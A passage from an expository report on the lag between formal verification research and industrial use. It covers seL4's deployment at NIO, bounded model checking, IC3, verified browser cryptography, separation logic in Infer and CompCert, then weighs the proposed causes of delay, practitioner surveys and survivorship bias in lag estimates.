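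Designing a fast and flexible system on seL4 also takes expertise that few people have. Heiser writes that most successful deployments came either from close collaboration with seL4's creators or from companies that hired several graduates of his university, UNSW Sydney. NIO fits this description. Yanyan Shen, who leads the design of SkyOS-M, earned his doctorate at UNSW, and his colleague Dhammika Elkaduwe co-wrote the 2009 paper. Qu also lists a shortage of developers with microkernel experience as a continuing problem.

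NIO's experience shows how much work remains after a kernel is finished. In *Bridging Academia and Industry*, Shen, Elkaduwe and Swamy (2024) judged that turning a prototype into a product is at least ten times harder than building the prototype. One important test failed 40% of the time at first, and the team kept working until it passed 1,000 times in a row. If the team averaged 20 people over two years, SkyOS-M took about 40 person-years, nearly twice as much as seL4 and its first proof together.

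Regulation gave buyers little reason to prefer a verified kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describe a deadlock in which authorities will not require formal verification until the technology is mature, and companies will not pay to mature it until there is a market. The draft European standard for operating systems under the Cyber Resilience Act originally did not mention formal verification. The maker of a verified product would still have had to supply weaker evidence, such as a check for memory errors. June Andronick, who heads the Foundation, proposed three additions that recognize formal verification as a way to reduce security risks, and the drafters have accepted them.

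Several new operating systems supply what the kernel lacks. LionsOS, from Heiser's group at UNSW, is a free system for embedded devices. Developers assemble it from small modules, each running in its own seL4-protected process. They fix the arrangement when they build the system, so they do not have to handle capabilities themselves. Each module does only one job, so it can be very simple. The LionsOS driver for one network controller, written by a second-year student, has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. For devices without such a driver, LionsOS can run the Linux driver in a virtual machine, which is slower but keeps the driver's bugs away from the rest of the system.

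Kry10 sells a commercial operating system on seL4 and has written a manual to help customers get safety-critical products certified. MEP, which makes voice systems for air-traffic controllers, uses seL4 in its SureVoice product. Heiser thinks systems such as LionsOS and Kry10 OS have solved the usability problem. But he is promoting his own group's work, and in March 2026 the only third-party LionsOS products he could point to were still on the way.

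### What the proofs cover in real systems

A company that uses seL4 gets a verified kernel only if the proofs cover its particular combination of processor, circuit board and settings, and engineers often need a combination they don't cover. When a new DARPA project began in 2024, seL4 ran on 29 hardware platforms, but its proofs held for only five. A year later, Klein reported that his company Proofcraft had raised the share of Arm platforms with proofs from 13% to 90% by making the proofs less dependent on the details of each board.

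The table shows the main configurations in late 2026. It combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with proofs that the Foundation has announced since.

| Configuration | Does the C code match the specification? | Integrity and confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, one core | Proved | Proved |
| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines, one core | Proved | Not proved |
| 64-bit Arm, one core | Proved | Proved; confidentiality since 2026 |
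| 64-bit RISC-V, one core | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit Intel, one core, no virtual machines | Proved | Not proved |
| Mixed-criticality scheduling on RISC-V | Proved in 2026 | Not proved |
| Mixed-criticality scheduling on Arm | In progress | Not proved |
| Several cores | Not proved | Not proved |

Even the Unmanned Little Bird apparently relied on protection that had not been proved. It used a virtual machine to contain the attackers, but in 2017 no configuration with virtual machines had an integrity proof. Until that year, the team had not finished proving that the code for virtual machines on 32-bit Arm met its specification.

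The largest gap concerns multicore processors. The 2009 proof treats each call to the kernel as one uninterrupted step, but two cores can run kernel code at the same time and change the same data. seL4's usual multicore version prevents this with a lock that lets only one core into the kernel at once. NIO uses this version, which nobody has proved correct. Shen and colleagues found around 3,000 defects while developing SkyOS-M, but only two were in the kernel. Both were in the unproved multicore code, one in the lock and the other in the signals that cores send each other. The rest of SkyOS-M had no formal verification, and NIO relied on thousands of automated tests.

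Finding only two of 3,000 bugs in the kernel is a good result, but it doesn't show how much the proof contributed. The kernel is a small part of the system and had been in use for years, so most of the bugs would have been elsewhere even without the proof.

In 2024, Shen and colleagues' wish list included a "verified big-lock kernel". In its *Development Roadmap*, the seL4 Foundation plans a proof for a different design, the multikernel, by the third quarter of 2028. A multikernel runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core and keeps the copies' data separate, so each copy behaves much like the single-core kernel that the team has already verified. NIO would have to change its system's design to benefit from this proof.

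Mixed-criticality scheduling lets a safety-critical task share a processor with less important ones. A network driver, for example, might get at most 2 microseconds in every 10, which limits it to 20% of the processor's time. The Foundation calls this feature indispensable for uses such as cars. In 2020, seL4's makers expected to finish the feature's proof early that year. The date on the roadmap then moved to the end of 2020, and the work later depended on donations. The proof for RISC-V processors arrived in 2026, six years late.

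Changes to the kernel often take much longer to prove correct than to write. The 2009 paper gives two examples. One new system call took a day to design and write, and less than a week of work to prove correct. Support for interrupts and separate address spaces took several person-months to write and 1.5 to 2 person-years to prove correct.

Bugs still turn up in the unproved parts. In 2024 the seL4 Foundation fixed a crash that affected multicore Arm systems with virtual machines. Its *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed another bug, present since version 4.0.0, in virtual machines on Intel processors. Releases in 2026 fixed further problems in code outside the proofs, several of which the AI company Anthropic had reported.

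### Eight years to a helicopter, fifteen to a car

The table shows the lag from the pilot project in November 2004 and from the 2009 proof. The team published several papers between those dates, so the lag from first publication falls between the values in the two columns.

| Step | Year | Years from 2004 | Years from 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DornerWorks begins customer work | 2015 | 11 | 6 |
| Flight of the Unmanned Little Bird | 2017 | 13 | 8 |
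| Approved defence communication device | by 2020 | at most 16 | at most 11 |
| "Steal this drone" contest | 2021 | 17 | 12 |
| Mass production of the ONVO L60 | 2024 | 20 | 15 |

The best-documented date for a defence trial is 2017, eight years after the proof. The flight that year was a research demonstration on a real aircraft, with seL4's makers as partners. First industrial use probably came earlier, at DornerWorks, but the Foundation does not name the products. A strict reader might count only the communication device, which had been approved for service by 2020.

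seL4 reached mass production 15 years after the proof and 20 years after the project started. NIO planned to use the full SkyOS family in more than ten models, which can count as routine use if one large firm is enough. Across the car industry, seL4 is still rare, while QNX, a commercial microkernel without such a proof, is in more than 275 million cars. So car makers were willing to use microkernels long before NIO chose a verified one.

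seL4 is also an application of Hoare's 1969 article on program proof. Counted from there, 40 years passed before the proof and 55 before the car. NIO needed only about three of those years to get from a small prototype to mass production.

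## Have newer formal methods reached industry faster?

NIO moved quickly from prototype to car because the kernel, its proof and some people who understood both already existed. Newer formal methods might reach industry faster for the same reason. An inventor in 2010 had access to tools, trained engineers and paying customers that the Cousots and Clarke lacked.

Three newer methods, bounded model checking (1999), the IC3 algorithm (2010) and verified cryptographic code (2016–19), reached products within about three years of publication. Two others took longer. Separation logic took about 13 years to reach Facebook's programmers, and the CompCert compiler took 9 to 12 years to reach a certified product. All five build on much older work, so the time each took can be counted from either the new result or its foundations.

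### Bounded model checking

By the late 1990s Intel and IBM had their own model checkers, but the BDDs for larger circuits did not fit in memory. In 1999 Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, proposed using a SAT solver instead. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and either finds true-or-false values for its variables that make the formula true, or reports that no such values exist. If a property P should hold in every state, this formula describes a counterexample of k steps:

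I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)

In this formula, I means that s₀ is a starting state, T means that each state can follow the one before, and ¬P means that the last state violates the property. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they describe a counterexample step by step. If it finds none, the engineer increases k and tries again.

The 1999 paper gives the example of a three-bit register. At each step the bits move along one place and a 0 should enter, so the register should be empty after three steps, but the designer has mistakenly fed in a 1 instead. The formula describes a run of three states, which has nine bits in total. It requires that each state follows from the previous one, that the last state leads back to one of the three, and that no state is 000. The solver can satisfy it by setting all nine bits to 1, which means the register can stay full forever.

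The method rarely proves that a circuit is correct, because a search of k steps would miss a counterexample that needs k + 1. Every finite system has a length beyond which further search is unnecessary, but Clarke and colleagues note that the computed limits are often too large to reach. With the solvers of 2003, engineers could seldom search beyond 80 clock cycles.

*Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) collects comparisons between SAT-based and BDD-based checkers. On a 16-bit multiplier, a BDD-based checker needed 29 minutes for the eighth output bit and more than a gigabyte of memory for the ninth. The SAT-based checker verified each of the 16 bits in under four minutes, using at most 5 megabytes. Of 17 Intel circuits, Intel's BDD tool solved 10 and its SAT tool solved 14. Both tools ran with default settings, and the BDD tool could do better if an engineer chose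 the variable order by hand.

The inventors of bounded model checking tried it on a PowerPC processor at Motorola in 1999. By 2001 Intel had tested it on parts of the Pentium 4, and Compaq had used it to look for bugs in the memory system of an Alpha processor. According to Biere and colleagues, most relevant companies adopted it within three years. They were judging their own invention, and one of them worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design tools, but the published tests by IBM, Intel and Compaq support their claim.

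Adoption required little new work because the new method used circuit models and temporal logic properties that the companies already had, and their engineers could already read a counterexample. Some companies ran both kinds of checker in parallel and stopped the slower one when the other finished.

Advances in SAT solvers also helped. Chaff, released in mid-2001, was on average almost ten times as fast as earlier solvers. It found the known bugs in all 13 designs of an IBM test set, while an older solver, GRASP, failed on three even after special tuning. SAT solving was much older. Stanford lecture slides date the Davis–Putnam algorithm, an ancestor of these solvers, to 1960.

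### IC3

IC3 also uses a SAT solver, but it can prove that a property holds for runs of any length. Its inventor, Aaron Bradley, published it in March 2010. He explains the idea in *Understanding IC3* with a small program. The program starts with x = 1 and y = 1, and each step adds x to y and then adds 1 to x. Suppose we want to prove that y is always at least 1. The simplest attempt is to assume y ≥ 1 and show that it still holds one step later. This fails for x = −1 and y = 1, because the next y is 0.

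The program never reaches that state, but the proof does not yet rule it out. Adding the fact x ≥ 0 rules it out, because x ≥ 0 is true at the start, every step preserves it, and together with y ≥ 1 it guarantees that the next y is at least 1.

IC3 finds such facts automatically for circuits:

1. The SAT solver finds a state from which one step violates the property.
2. IC3 tries to show that the circuit cannot reach this state within a certain number of steps. If the state has a possible predecessor, IC3 deals with the predecessor first.
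3. When it succeeds, it drops every bit of the state that the argument did not need. The resulting fact then excludes many similar states at once.
4. If the facts that hold for i steps are the same as those for i + 1 steps, they hold forever and the proof is complete. If the chain of predecessors leads back to a starting state, the chain is a counterexample.

Each question to the solver covers only one step of the circuit, whereas the formula in bounded model checking grows with k.

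A few months after publication, IC3 came third in the 2010 hardware model checking competition, narrowly behind two mature systems that each combined several methods. Een, Mishchenko and Brayton then wrote a simpler and faster version, described in *Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability*. It solved more problems than interpolation, the strongest single method until then, and some of those problems came from industrial partners. By 2012 Bradley could report many implementations, and industrial users had used IC3 to find deep bugs that other formal techniques could not.

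IBM's documents show roughly when IC3 arrived at the company. *Hardware Verification Foundations* (Baumgartner, 2011), dated May 2011, included IC3 in a chart of advances in model checking, but this does not show that IBM's designers were using it. By January 2013, IC3 was one of 23 methods listed for IBM's in-house verification tool (IBM, 2013). The tool had almost 200 users a month, compared with fewer than ten experts in the early days of model checking at IBM. It chose methods automatically, so designers could use IC3 without having heard of it.

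The lag to first industrial use was therefore probably three years or less. IC3 is now the main engine in several leading verification tools, according to *IC3 with Internal Signals* (2023). So IC3 took at most 13 years to reach routine use, and probably far fewer.

IC3 spread fast among people who already used model checking, but those users were still a minority. Baumgartner put annual revenue from simulation tools at about $530 million in 2011, compared with $41 million for model checking.

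### Verified cryptography in browsers

Browsers encrypt connections with arithmetic on numbers of about 255 bits, which programs must split into pieces that fit a processor's registers. Programmers make mistakes with the carries between pieces, and random tests seldom reveal them. In *HACL∗*, Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues counted 11 security notices since 2016 for the basic routines of OpenSSL, a widely used library. Six were for memory errors, three for secrets that leaked through timing, and two for wrong arithmetic.

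HACL∗ is a library of about 7,000 lines of C with proofs against all three kinds of error. Its developers write each routine twice in F∗, a programming language whose types can express detailed specifications. The first version is a short specification, and the second is fast code. For Poly1305, a method of authenticating messages, the specification takes six lines to define the arithmetic, which uses remainders after division by 2¹³⁰ − 5. The fast code stores each number in three 64-bit words and leaves some bits free so that additions can postpone their carries. F∗ checks that the two versions agree, with help from Z3, an automatic theorem prover. A tool called KreMLin then translates the fast version into C. The result still depends on the correctness of F∗, Z3, KreMLin and the C compiler.

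Mozilla (2017) announced on 13 September 2017 that the test version of Firefox included the HACL∗ code for Curve25519, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. The HACL∗ paper appeared at a conference about seven weeks later. The code reached ordinary users in Firefox 57 that November, and Mozilla added two more verified algorithms in Firefox 60. The lag is one year if counted from a 2016 paper in which members of the same team verified elliptic curves in F∗.

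Mozilla also had a practical reason to switch, since the verified code performed 19,500 key operations per second and the old code 15,100. The researchers and Mozilla worked closely together. *HACL∗ in Mozilla Firefox* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2018), a conference talk on the project, lists four researchers and four people from Mozilla as authors.

Fiat Cryptography, a project at MIT, generates the code instead. In *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2019) encoded expert programmers' tricks as general templates in the proof assistant Coq and proved them correct for all suitable parameters. One trick avoids slow division. For example, 1,000 is 7 × 128 + 104, and 128 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 127 (2⁷ − 1), so 1,000 leaves a remainder of 7 + 104 = 111. The same trick works for Curve25519's much larger number, 2²⁵⁵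 − 19, but 2²⁵⁵ leaves a remainder of 19, so the number in the place of 7 has to be multiplied by 19.

A user supplies the number and the processor's word size, and a verified compiler produces fast code for that combination. The compiler chooses a register size for each intermediate result by calculating the interval in which the result must lie. This is abstract interpretation with intervals, as in the Cousots' 1975 report.

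Erbsen and colleagues reported in their 2019 paper that the code was already in BoringSSL, the cryptographic library that Google uses in Chrome and Android. In a shorter version of the paper, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2020) estimated that about half of all secure connections opened by web browsers used the code. They multiplied Chrome's market share, about 60%, by the 90% of connections that used one of the two curves their code covered. In later slides, *Fiat Cryptography*, the team said the share was probably more than 95%.

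Both projects replaced individual functions inside a library. The rest of the browser called the new functions as before, and users received them in an ordinary update.

### Separation logic and Infer

Separation logic extends Hoare's method to programs that use pointers, which are variables that hold the address of a memory cell. When a program writes to the cell that x points to, it may also change the value that y points to, because both could hold the same address. In Hoare's original logic, a proof has to rule this out for every pair of pointers, and 100 pointers form 4,950 pairs.

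John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed a remedy around 2000, and its standard form dates from 2001. They added a connective, written ∗, which means that two statements are true of separate parts of memory. For example, x ↦ 1 ∗ y ↦ 2 means that x points to a cell containing 1 and y to a different cell containing 2. The frame rule then lets one conclude {P ∗ R} S {Q ∗ R} from {P} S {Q}, as long as S does not assign to any variable in R. This makes proofs local, because someone who has proved what S does to its own part of memory does not have to prove separately that R still holds for the rest.

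For some years, people using the logic either wrote proofs by hand or ran research tools on small programs. In 2009, O'Hearn and three colleagues published bi-abduction, a technique that lets an analyser work out automatically what memory each procedure needs. The analyser can then analyse procedures one at a time and repeat the work only for those that change. That same year, members of the group founded Monoidics to sell an analyser called Infer. Facebook bought the company in 2013, began using Infer on its mobile apps in 2014 and released it as open source in 2015.

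Facebook first ran Infer overnight and assigned the bugs it reported to programmers, who fixed almost none of them. The team then set Infer to comment on each code change during review, and programmers fixed more than 70% of the reported bugs, even though the analysis was essentially the same. Infer, as Facebook uses it, is not sound, which means it can miss bugs of the kinds it checks for.

Separation logic thus took about 13 years to reach regular use at Facebook, and bi-abduction took only five. Separation logic's first industrial use came sooner if Monoidics had earlier customers.

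### CompCert

A compiler can introduce errors into a correct program. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French institute INRIA developed CompCert, a C compiler proved not to do this. They wrote most of the compiler in Coq and proved that its machine code refines the C program, just as seL4's C code refines its specification. Leroy published the proof for the back end, the part that produces machine code, in January 2006.

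Independent tests soon supported the proof. In 2011 John Regehr's group at the University of Utah reported on a tool that generates random C programs to find bugs in compilers. Every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some of these programs. CompCert's errors were in parts that the proof did not then cover, and six years of processor time spent on testing found no errors in the verified part.

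CompCert had the advantages that are supposed to help newer methods reach industry faster. Coq had existed since the 1980s, INRIA employed experts in it, and aircraft makers already bought analysis tools from AbsInt, which later sold CompCert too. Yet the first commercial version of CompCert came out only in 2015. In 2018, engineers from AbsInt and MTU described how MTU had used CompCert for software that controls emergency generators in nuclear power plants and is certified under the nuclear standard IEC 60880.

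Certification was part of the reason. Makers of safety-critical systems must show the authorities that the machine code matches the source. For flight-control software, Airbus did this partly by turning off the compiler's optimizations, so that an inspector could trace each piece of machine code back to its source. A manufacturer that switches to CompCert has to make a new argument based on the proof, persuade the authorities to accept it and repeat much of its testing. Airbus engineers discussed these questions in a first evaluation of CompCert for flight-control software, published in 2011.

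CompCert also produced slower code than GCC, an ordinary compiler. The HACL∗ team therefore chose GCC for demanding uses, although compiling its C code with CompCert would have extended the proof to the machine code. Most C programmers have made the same choice, and CompCert has not reached routine use across the software industry.

### New results on old foundations

The table gives the lag from each new result, with the lag from an older foundation in brackets. The foundation for bounded model checking and IC3 is the 1981 work on model checking. For cryptography and separation logic it is Hoare's 1969 article, and for CompCert it is the first published proof of a compiler, by John McCarthy and James Painter in 1967. Other foundations could be chosen, such as Coq for Fiat Cryptography.

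| Case | New result | Foundation | Years to first industrial use | Years to routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | 1999 | 1981 | 0–2 (18–20) | 3 (21) |
| IC3 | 2010 | 1981 | at most 3 (32) | at most 13 (42) |
| HACL∗ in Firefox | 2016 | 1969 | 1 (48) | 1 (48) |
| Fiat Cryptography in Chrome | 2019 | 1969 | 0 (50) | 1 (51) |
| Separation logic in Infer | 2001 | 1969 | at most 13 (45) | 13–14 (45–46) |
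| CompCert | 2006 | 1967 | 9–12 (48–51) | not reached |

The newer cases took 18 to 51 years to get from their founding ideas to a product, which is no faster than the older ones. The lags measured from new results are mostly far shorter than those for abstract interpretation or type inference, but the comparison is misleading because those two were measured from the founding idea. Most of the short lags start with an improvement to a method that companies already used, or a new application of one.

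Improvements to existing methods also spread quickly in earlier decades. Symbolic model checking found errors in an industrial standard two years after its 1990 paper. So bounded model checking and IC3 probably reached industry quickly more because they built on existing methods than because they were recent.

The choice of cases also favours short lags. A method published in 2010 cannot yet have taken 40 years to reach industry, and the table omits methods from that period that are still unused. The average in Redwine and Riddle's study had the same flaw. These cases show that an addition can reach products within three years, but they don't show how often this happens.

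CompCert shows that existing tools and customers are not enough for a formal method to reach industry quickly. It replaced a component on which manufacturers had built years of certification evidence, whereas bounded model checking and verified cryptography fitted into systems that their users could update freely.

Only separation logic provides much evidence about how quickly new foundations reach industry, and even it extends Hoare's logic. It took 13 years, longer than the eight that model checking took to reach its first chip but shorter than the 24 to 29 that abstract interpretation took to produce a proof about a complete industrial program. A single case in the middle of the range for older methods is no evidence that new foundations now reach industry faster.

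## What made some delays longer than others?

The table gives the dates for the four main cases. Where it gives a range, the date depends on what counts as industrial or routine use.

| Case | Start | First industrial use | Routine use | Years to first industrial use | Years to routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract interpretation | 1975 | 1980–87 (2004 for a proof about a complete program) | 2009–18 | 5–12 (29) | 34–43 |
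| Model checking | 1981 | 1989 | 2000–05 | 8 | 19–24 |
| Hindley–Milner type inference | 1969 | by 1994 | 2014 | at most 25 | 45 |
| seL4 | 2004–09 | 2015 | 2024, at one car maker | 6–11 | 15–20 |

seL4 has the shortest lag to routine use partly because its clock starts late. It is a single product built on decades of earlier work on program proof, while the other three are general ideas.

### Waiting for technology, tools and demand

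A method cannot become routine until algorithms and computers can handle real products, ordinary engineers have a tool they can use, and someone wants the result enough to pay for it or change working habits. These three waits overlap, so any split of the years among them is a rough judgement.

For its first twenty years abstract interpretation had few customers, but more customers would not have helped much. Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues (2009) estimate in *Verification and Formal Methods*, a survey of industrial practice, that desktop computing power and storage grew perhaps 10,000-fold in two decades. At that rate, Astrée's 80-minute analysis of the A340 program would have taken about a year and a half on a desktop computer of 1983 and five or six days on one of 1993, and neither computer would have had enough memory. The technology therefore held the method back until roughly the mid-1990s,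 which accounts for the largest share of the delay. After that, it took some six years for Airbus to want an analyser of this kind, and about 17 more to build Astrée, turn it into a product and fit it into Airbus's process.

Technical limits delayed model checking for about nine years, until BDDs allowed checkers to handle large circuits in 1990. The delay over the next ten years came mainly from the tools. Intel wanted a model checker in 1990 but could not get a supported one, and its designers found properties hard to write until they could put them in the circuit code as assertions. Robert Kurshan, who checked AT&T's first chip, would probably attribute more of that decade's delay to a lack of demand, since in his view chip makers changed their habits only when ordinary testing became too expensive.

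Type inference was delayed mainly by a lack of demand. Anyone could use an ML compiler from the early 1980s, but for three decades few programmers did. Part of the delay was technical, because until 1998 nobody had worked out which parts of the method would suit a language with subtyping. But Swift didn't appear until 16 years after that work.

seL4's makers needed five years to produce the proof. Most of the remaining 15 years went into tools, because the kernel came without drivers, networking or a file system. Even NIO, a willing customer, needed about three years and a team that grew to 40 people to build a product on it. Demand was weak too. Car makers bought an unverified microkernel in very large numbers, so they evidently did not insist on a proof.

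### Do the proposed causes fit the cases?

People who study these delays have proposed at least six causes. Four cases are too few to separate those causes, but they can still show that a cause is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Industry can adopt a formal method without a costly public failure to prompt it. Model checking is associated with the Pentium bug and abstract interpretation with Ariane 5, but type inference and seL4 spread without a comparable disaster. Intel had tried to buy a model checker several years before the Pentium bug, and Airbus turned to Astrée because its testing costs were growing too fast. Failures also don't guarantee adoption. Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020), in *Formal Methods*, cite estimates that software failures cost more than €250 billion a year worldwide. One error in brain-scanning software put about 3,500 research papers in doubt. Yet they see no real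 change in how industry develops software.

Who pays for the errors seems to matter more. Intel could not patch a faulty circuit after selling it. In 1986 the British chip maker Inmos began to design a floating-point unit for its transputer, a processor for parallel computing. Conventional development required months of testing, so Inmos started a formal development alongside it. Woodcock and colleagues report that the formal version was ready at least three months sooner, when each month of delay would have cost an estimated $1 million. Amazon's cloud division began using the specification language TLA+ in 2011 to meet its contractual obligations, according to Huisman and colleagues. By contrast, *The HACMS program*, a 2017 paper on the DARPA programme that rebuilt the Unmanned Little Bird, says full proof will probably always cost too much for some businesses, such as web-based entertainment,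 unless regulation, liability or insurance requires it. Type inference did not need buyers with so much to lose from errors, because it took so little effort to use.

Automation reduces what a method requires of its users. The software for Line 14 of the Paris metro, written with a formal method called B, required 27,800 proofs. A tool completed all but 8.1% of them automatically, and people spent 7.1 person-months on the rest. The software for a later shuttle line at Roissy airport had almost twice as much code and required 43,610 proofs, but people had to help with only 3.3% of them, which took 4.6 person-months. However, type inference, the most automatic of the four main methods, took the longest to become routine. Programmers who adopted ML in 1985 did not need to understand unification, but they had to give up C or Pascal and all the code written in them.

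How well a method fit existing work explains more of the differences. Model checkers could read the circuit descriptions that designers already wrote. Most programmers got type inference through languages they were learning for other reasons. Astrée accepted Airbus's C code unchanged but did not work with the company's other tools, and the process that connected them came nine years after Astrée's commercial release. Among the newer methods, bounded model checking used models and properties that companies already had and spread in about three years, while CompCert disrupted existing certification evidence and is still rare. seL4 is the exception. It fits existing software badly because customers have to rebuild their systems around it, but only one firm had to do so for seL4 to count as routine in this report.

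Certification rules have slowed adoption at least as often as they have helped. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, appeared in 2011. It does not require formal methods, but a supplement published with it, DO-333, explains how manufacturers can use them as evidence. Airbus had been using Astrée for seven years by then, and two related tools were already part of its approved process, so the supplement cannot explain those early uses. The supplement may have made the company-wide process of 2018 easier to approve. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, recommends formal verification for the two highest of its four safety levels, but carmakers can choose other techniques. But Susan Gerhart and two colleagues studied 12 industrial projects in 1993 and concluded that regulatory support had been important in encouraging adoption.

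In all four cases, someone close to the research brought the idea into industry. Alain Deutsch took abstract interpretation from his doctorate to PolySpace, Kurshan met Intel's designers while teaching a course, Andrew Kennedy brought his experience of ML compilers to .NET, and graduates of UNSW Sydney work on seL4 at NIO. Pfleeger cites research that found personal contact to be the most common and most effective way for organizations to take up new technology. She says this works best with the most adventurous users, while more cautious ones wait for a well-packaged product or a recommendation from their usual supplier, and the last adopters wait until a rule requires it.

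The four histories mostly follow this pattern, in which the first uses depended on experts and routine use depended on products. But it is hard to give many customers the kind of personal help Airbus needed with Astrée.

### Redwine and Riddle's factors

Redwine and Riddle drew up their own list of causes in 1985. As Locklear summarizes it, they considered six conditions critical, meaning that promoting a technology without them was practically pointless:

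- a thoroughly developed idea
- a clearly recognized need
- the flexibility to suit different users
- reports of good experience elsewhere
- committed managers
- training with plenty of examples

Other factors only slow a technology down, such as high cost, unhelpful contracts and the discomfort of people who have long worked competently in another way. A technology moves faster if it is simple, meets a strong unmet need or is a small extension of something already in use. Technically knowledgeable managers also speed it up.

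The last of these fits the record well, as bounded model checking and IC3 show. The claim about unmet need fits less well. Eight years passed between the Ariane 5 explosion and Airbus's operational use of Astrée, and six between the Pentium bug and the Pentium 4, although Redwine and Riddle thought a crucial need made adoption almost instantaneous. They also assumed in their critical conditions that users know they are adopting something, but Java programmers needed neither training in type theory nor their managers' approval to write `var`.

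The need for long-term maintenance delayed both model checking and abstract interpretation, although it does not appear on Redwine and Riddle's list. Kurshan's first customers at AT&T had a good experience with his tool but would not use it again without paid maintenance. Airbus also worried about the long-term maintenance of Astrée.

### What surveys of practitioners and experts found

Woodcock and colleagues collected questionnaires on 54 industrial projects between November 2007 and October 2008. They asked what each project had built, which techniques it had used, how experienced the team was, and whether formal methods had changed the project's duration, cost and quality. Quality had improved in 92% of projects and worsened in none. Formal methods had shortened 30% of the projects and lengthened 10%, and respondents saw no effect or could not judge for the rest. The survey provided almost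 no information on cost, with 4% reporting a saving, 6% an increase, and 90% no effect or no data.

The survey also suggests that automation and expertise matter. Model checking appeared in 3 of 21 projects from the 1990s and 16 of 27 from the following decade, while the share using proof fell slightly. Only about 8% of projects had teams with no previous experience of the techniques. Woodcock and colleagues call their sample "highly biased" because they chose projects they knew of, and because people who disliked formal methods were less likely to reply. The results therefore reflect how committed users work, and are weak evidence about companies that tried a formal method and gave up.

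A later survey, *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020), put 30 questions to 170 leading specialists in June 2020, and 130 of them answered. One question asked what limits wider adoption by industry, and experts could choose up to 12 answers. The table shows some of the answers.

| Obstacle | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack training in formal methods | 71.5% |
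| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Formal methods are poorly integrated into industrial design work | 66.9% |
| Formal methods are hard to learn | 63.8% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| Managers do not know about formal methods | 57.7% |
| Formal methods are poorly integrated into certification | 46.9% |
| Formal methods cost too much, with no immediate benefit in view | 26.9% |
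| Other ways of improving quality work better | 13.1% |

Lack of training ranks first here, although type inference spread without any training. Poor tools and poor integration also rank high, as they do in the four cases. These experts work on formal methods, so they may be too quick to blame other people's ignorance rather than conclude that the alternatives are better. But they also criticized their own field. Two thirds agreed that academic researchers put too little effort into robust, usable tools, and 61% agreed that they care too much about novelty. One expert complained that some standards still mention methods from the 1980s, such as VDM and Z, which delays the adoption of newer ones.

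Mario Gleirscher and Diego Marmsoler surveyed 216 people, mainly in Europe and North America, about formal methods in mission-critical software. Respondents found the methods useful and intended to use them more, but also found them difficult to use. Scalability, skills and education were among the main problems. In a smaller survey of 31 people at nine aerospace organizations, summarized by Garavel and colleagues, the top three barriers were education, tools and the industrial environment. The *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* suggested, among other remedies, requiring formal methods in new contracts and giving manufacturers credit for them in certification.

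### Researchers, industry or cost?

Huisman and colleagues partly blame their fellow researchers for the delays. Universities reward new results, so researchers build a prototype that shows an idea works, then move on. Such prototypes reach level 3 to 5 on the nine-level scale often used to rate how ready a technology is, while industry needs at least level 8. Closing the gap takes ordinary engineering, which brings little academic credit or funding. Many of the field's successes therefore depend on one researcher who builds a relationship with a company and adapts a tool to its software.

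They also describe obstacles in industry. A team must make vague requirements precise before it can prove anything, and this can take around 30% of a project's time before anyone writes code. Managers under pressure to release a product find it hard to accept that delay without reliable figures for the later savings.

White, Matthews and Chapman (2017), in *Formal verification*, are less sympathetic to industry. They describe twenty years of building security- and safety-critical systems with formal techniques at the firm Altran UK, and write that the wider software industry "remains resistant" to a "proven solution". Altran sells such work, so it has an interest in this view. Its projects show that formal methods can succeed on critical systems, but not that they would pay for themselves in ordinary software.

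Hillel Wayne, who teaches and writes about formal methods, thinks most companies were sensible not to use them. In Computer Things' *There Was No Formal Methods Winter* (2021), which he admits he wrote without much research, he argues that techniques for improving software compete on how much correctness they deliver for their cost. Formal methods can come closest to perfection, but testing, code review and safer languages deliver most of the benefit for far less money, and that is enough for most software. Wayne asks whether users would prefer a messaging app that never crashes or one that crashes once a week but runs three times as fast. The Line 14 software took six years of work and two purpose-built compilers, which few other customers would have paid for.

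The dispute depends on whether formal methods would have saved money for the companies that ignored them, which few people have measured. When Woodcock and colleagues asked about cost, nine out of ten answers contained nothing useful. Of the experts Garavel surveyed, 15% thought formal methods pay off immediately and 59% in the medium and long term, but these are opinions from people who favour the methods.

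The case histories support Wayne more than White and colleagues, because companies' interest in formal methods changed with cost. Cost would have made little difference if stubbornness were the main problem. Intel's engineers judged formal verification a poor investment when they added it to full testing, but a good one when it replaced much of the testing. Airbus became interested when the cost of testing rose. Wayne names Z3, the automatic prover later used to verify cryptographic code for Firefox, as the advance that did most to reduce the cost of formal methods. Huisman and colleagues' argument is compatible with this, because academic neglect of tools helps to explain why the cost stayed high for so long.

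### The methods that never arrived

All four main cases eventually succeeded, so their average lag, like Redwine and Riddle's, leaves out every method that industry has not adopted. This makes it too short to use as a forecast for a new idea. The following invented example shows the size of the error. An observer in 2020 looks at five methods, three of which industry has adopted.

| Method | Published | Routine use | Years |
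|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1970 | 1980 | 10 |
| B | 1970 | 1990 | 20 |
| C | 1980 | 2010 | 30 |
| D | 1980 | not yet | 40 so far |
| E | 2005 | not yet | 15 so far |

The completed lags average 20 years. Including D and E at their elapsed times raises the average to 23 years, which is still too low because both will take longer than they already have, if they reach industry at all.

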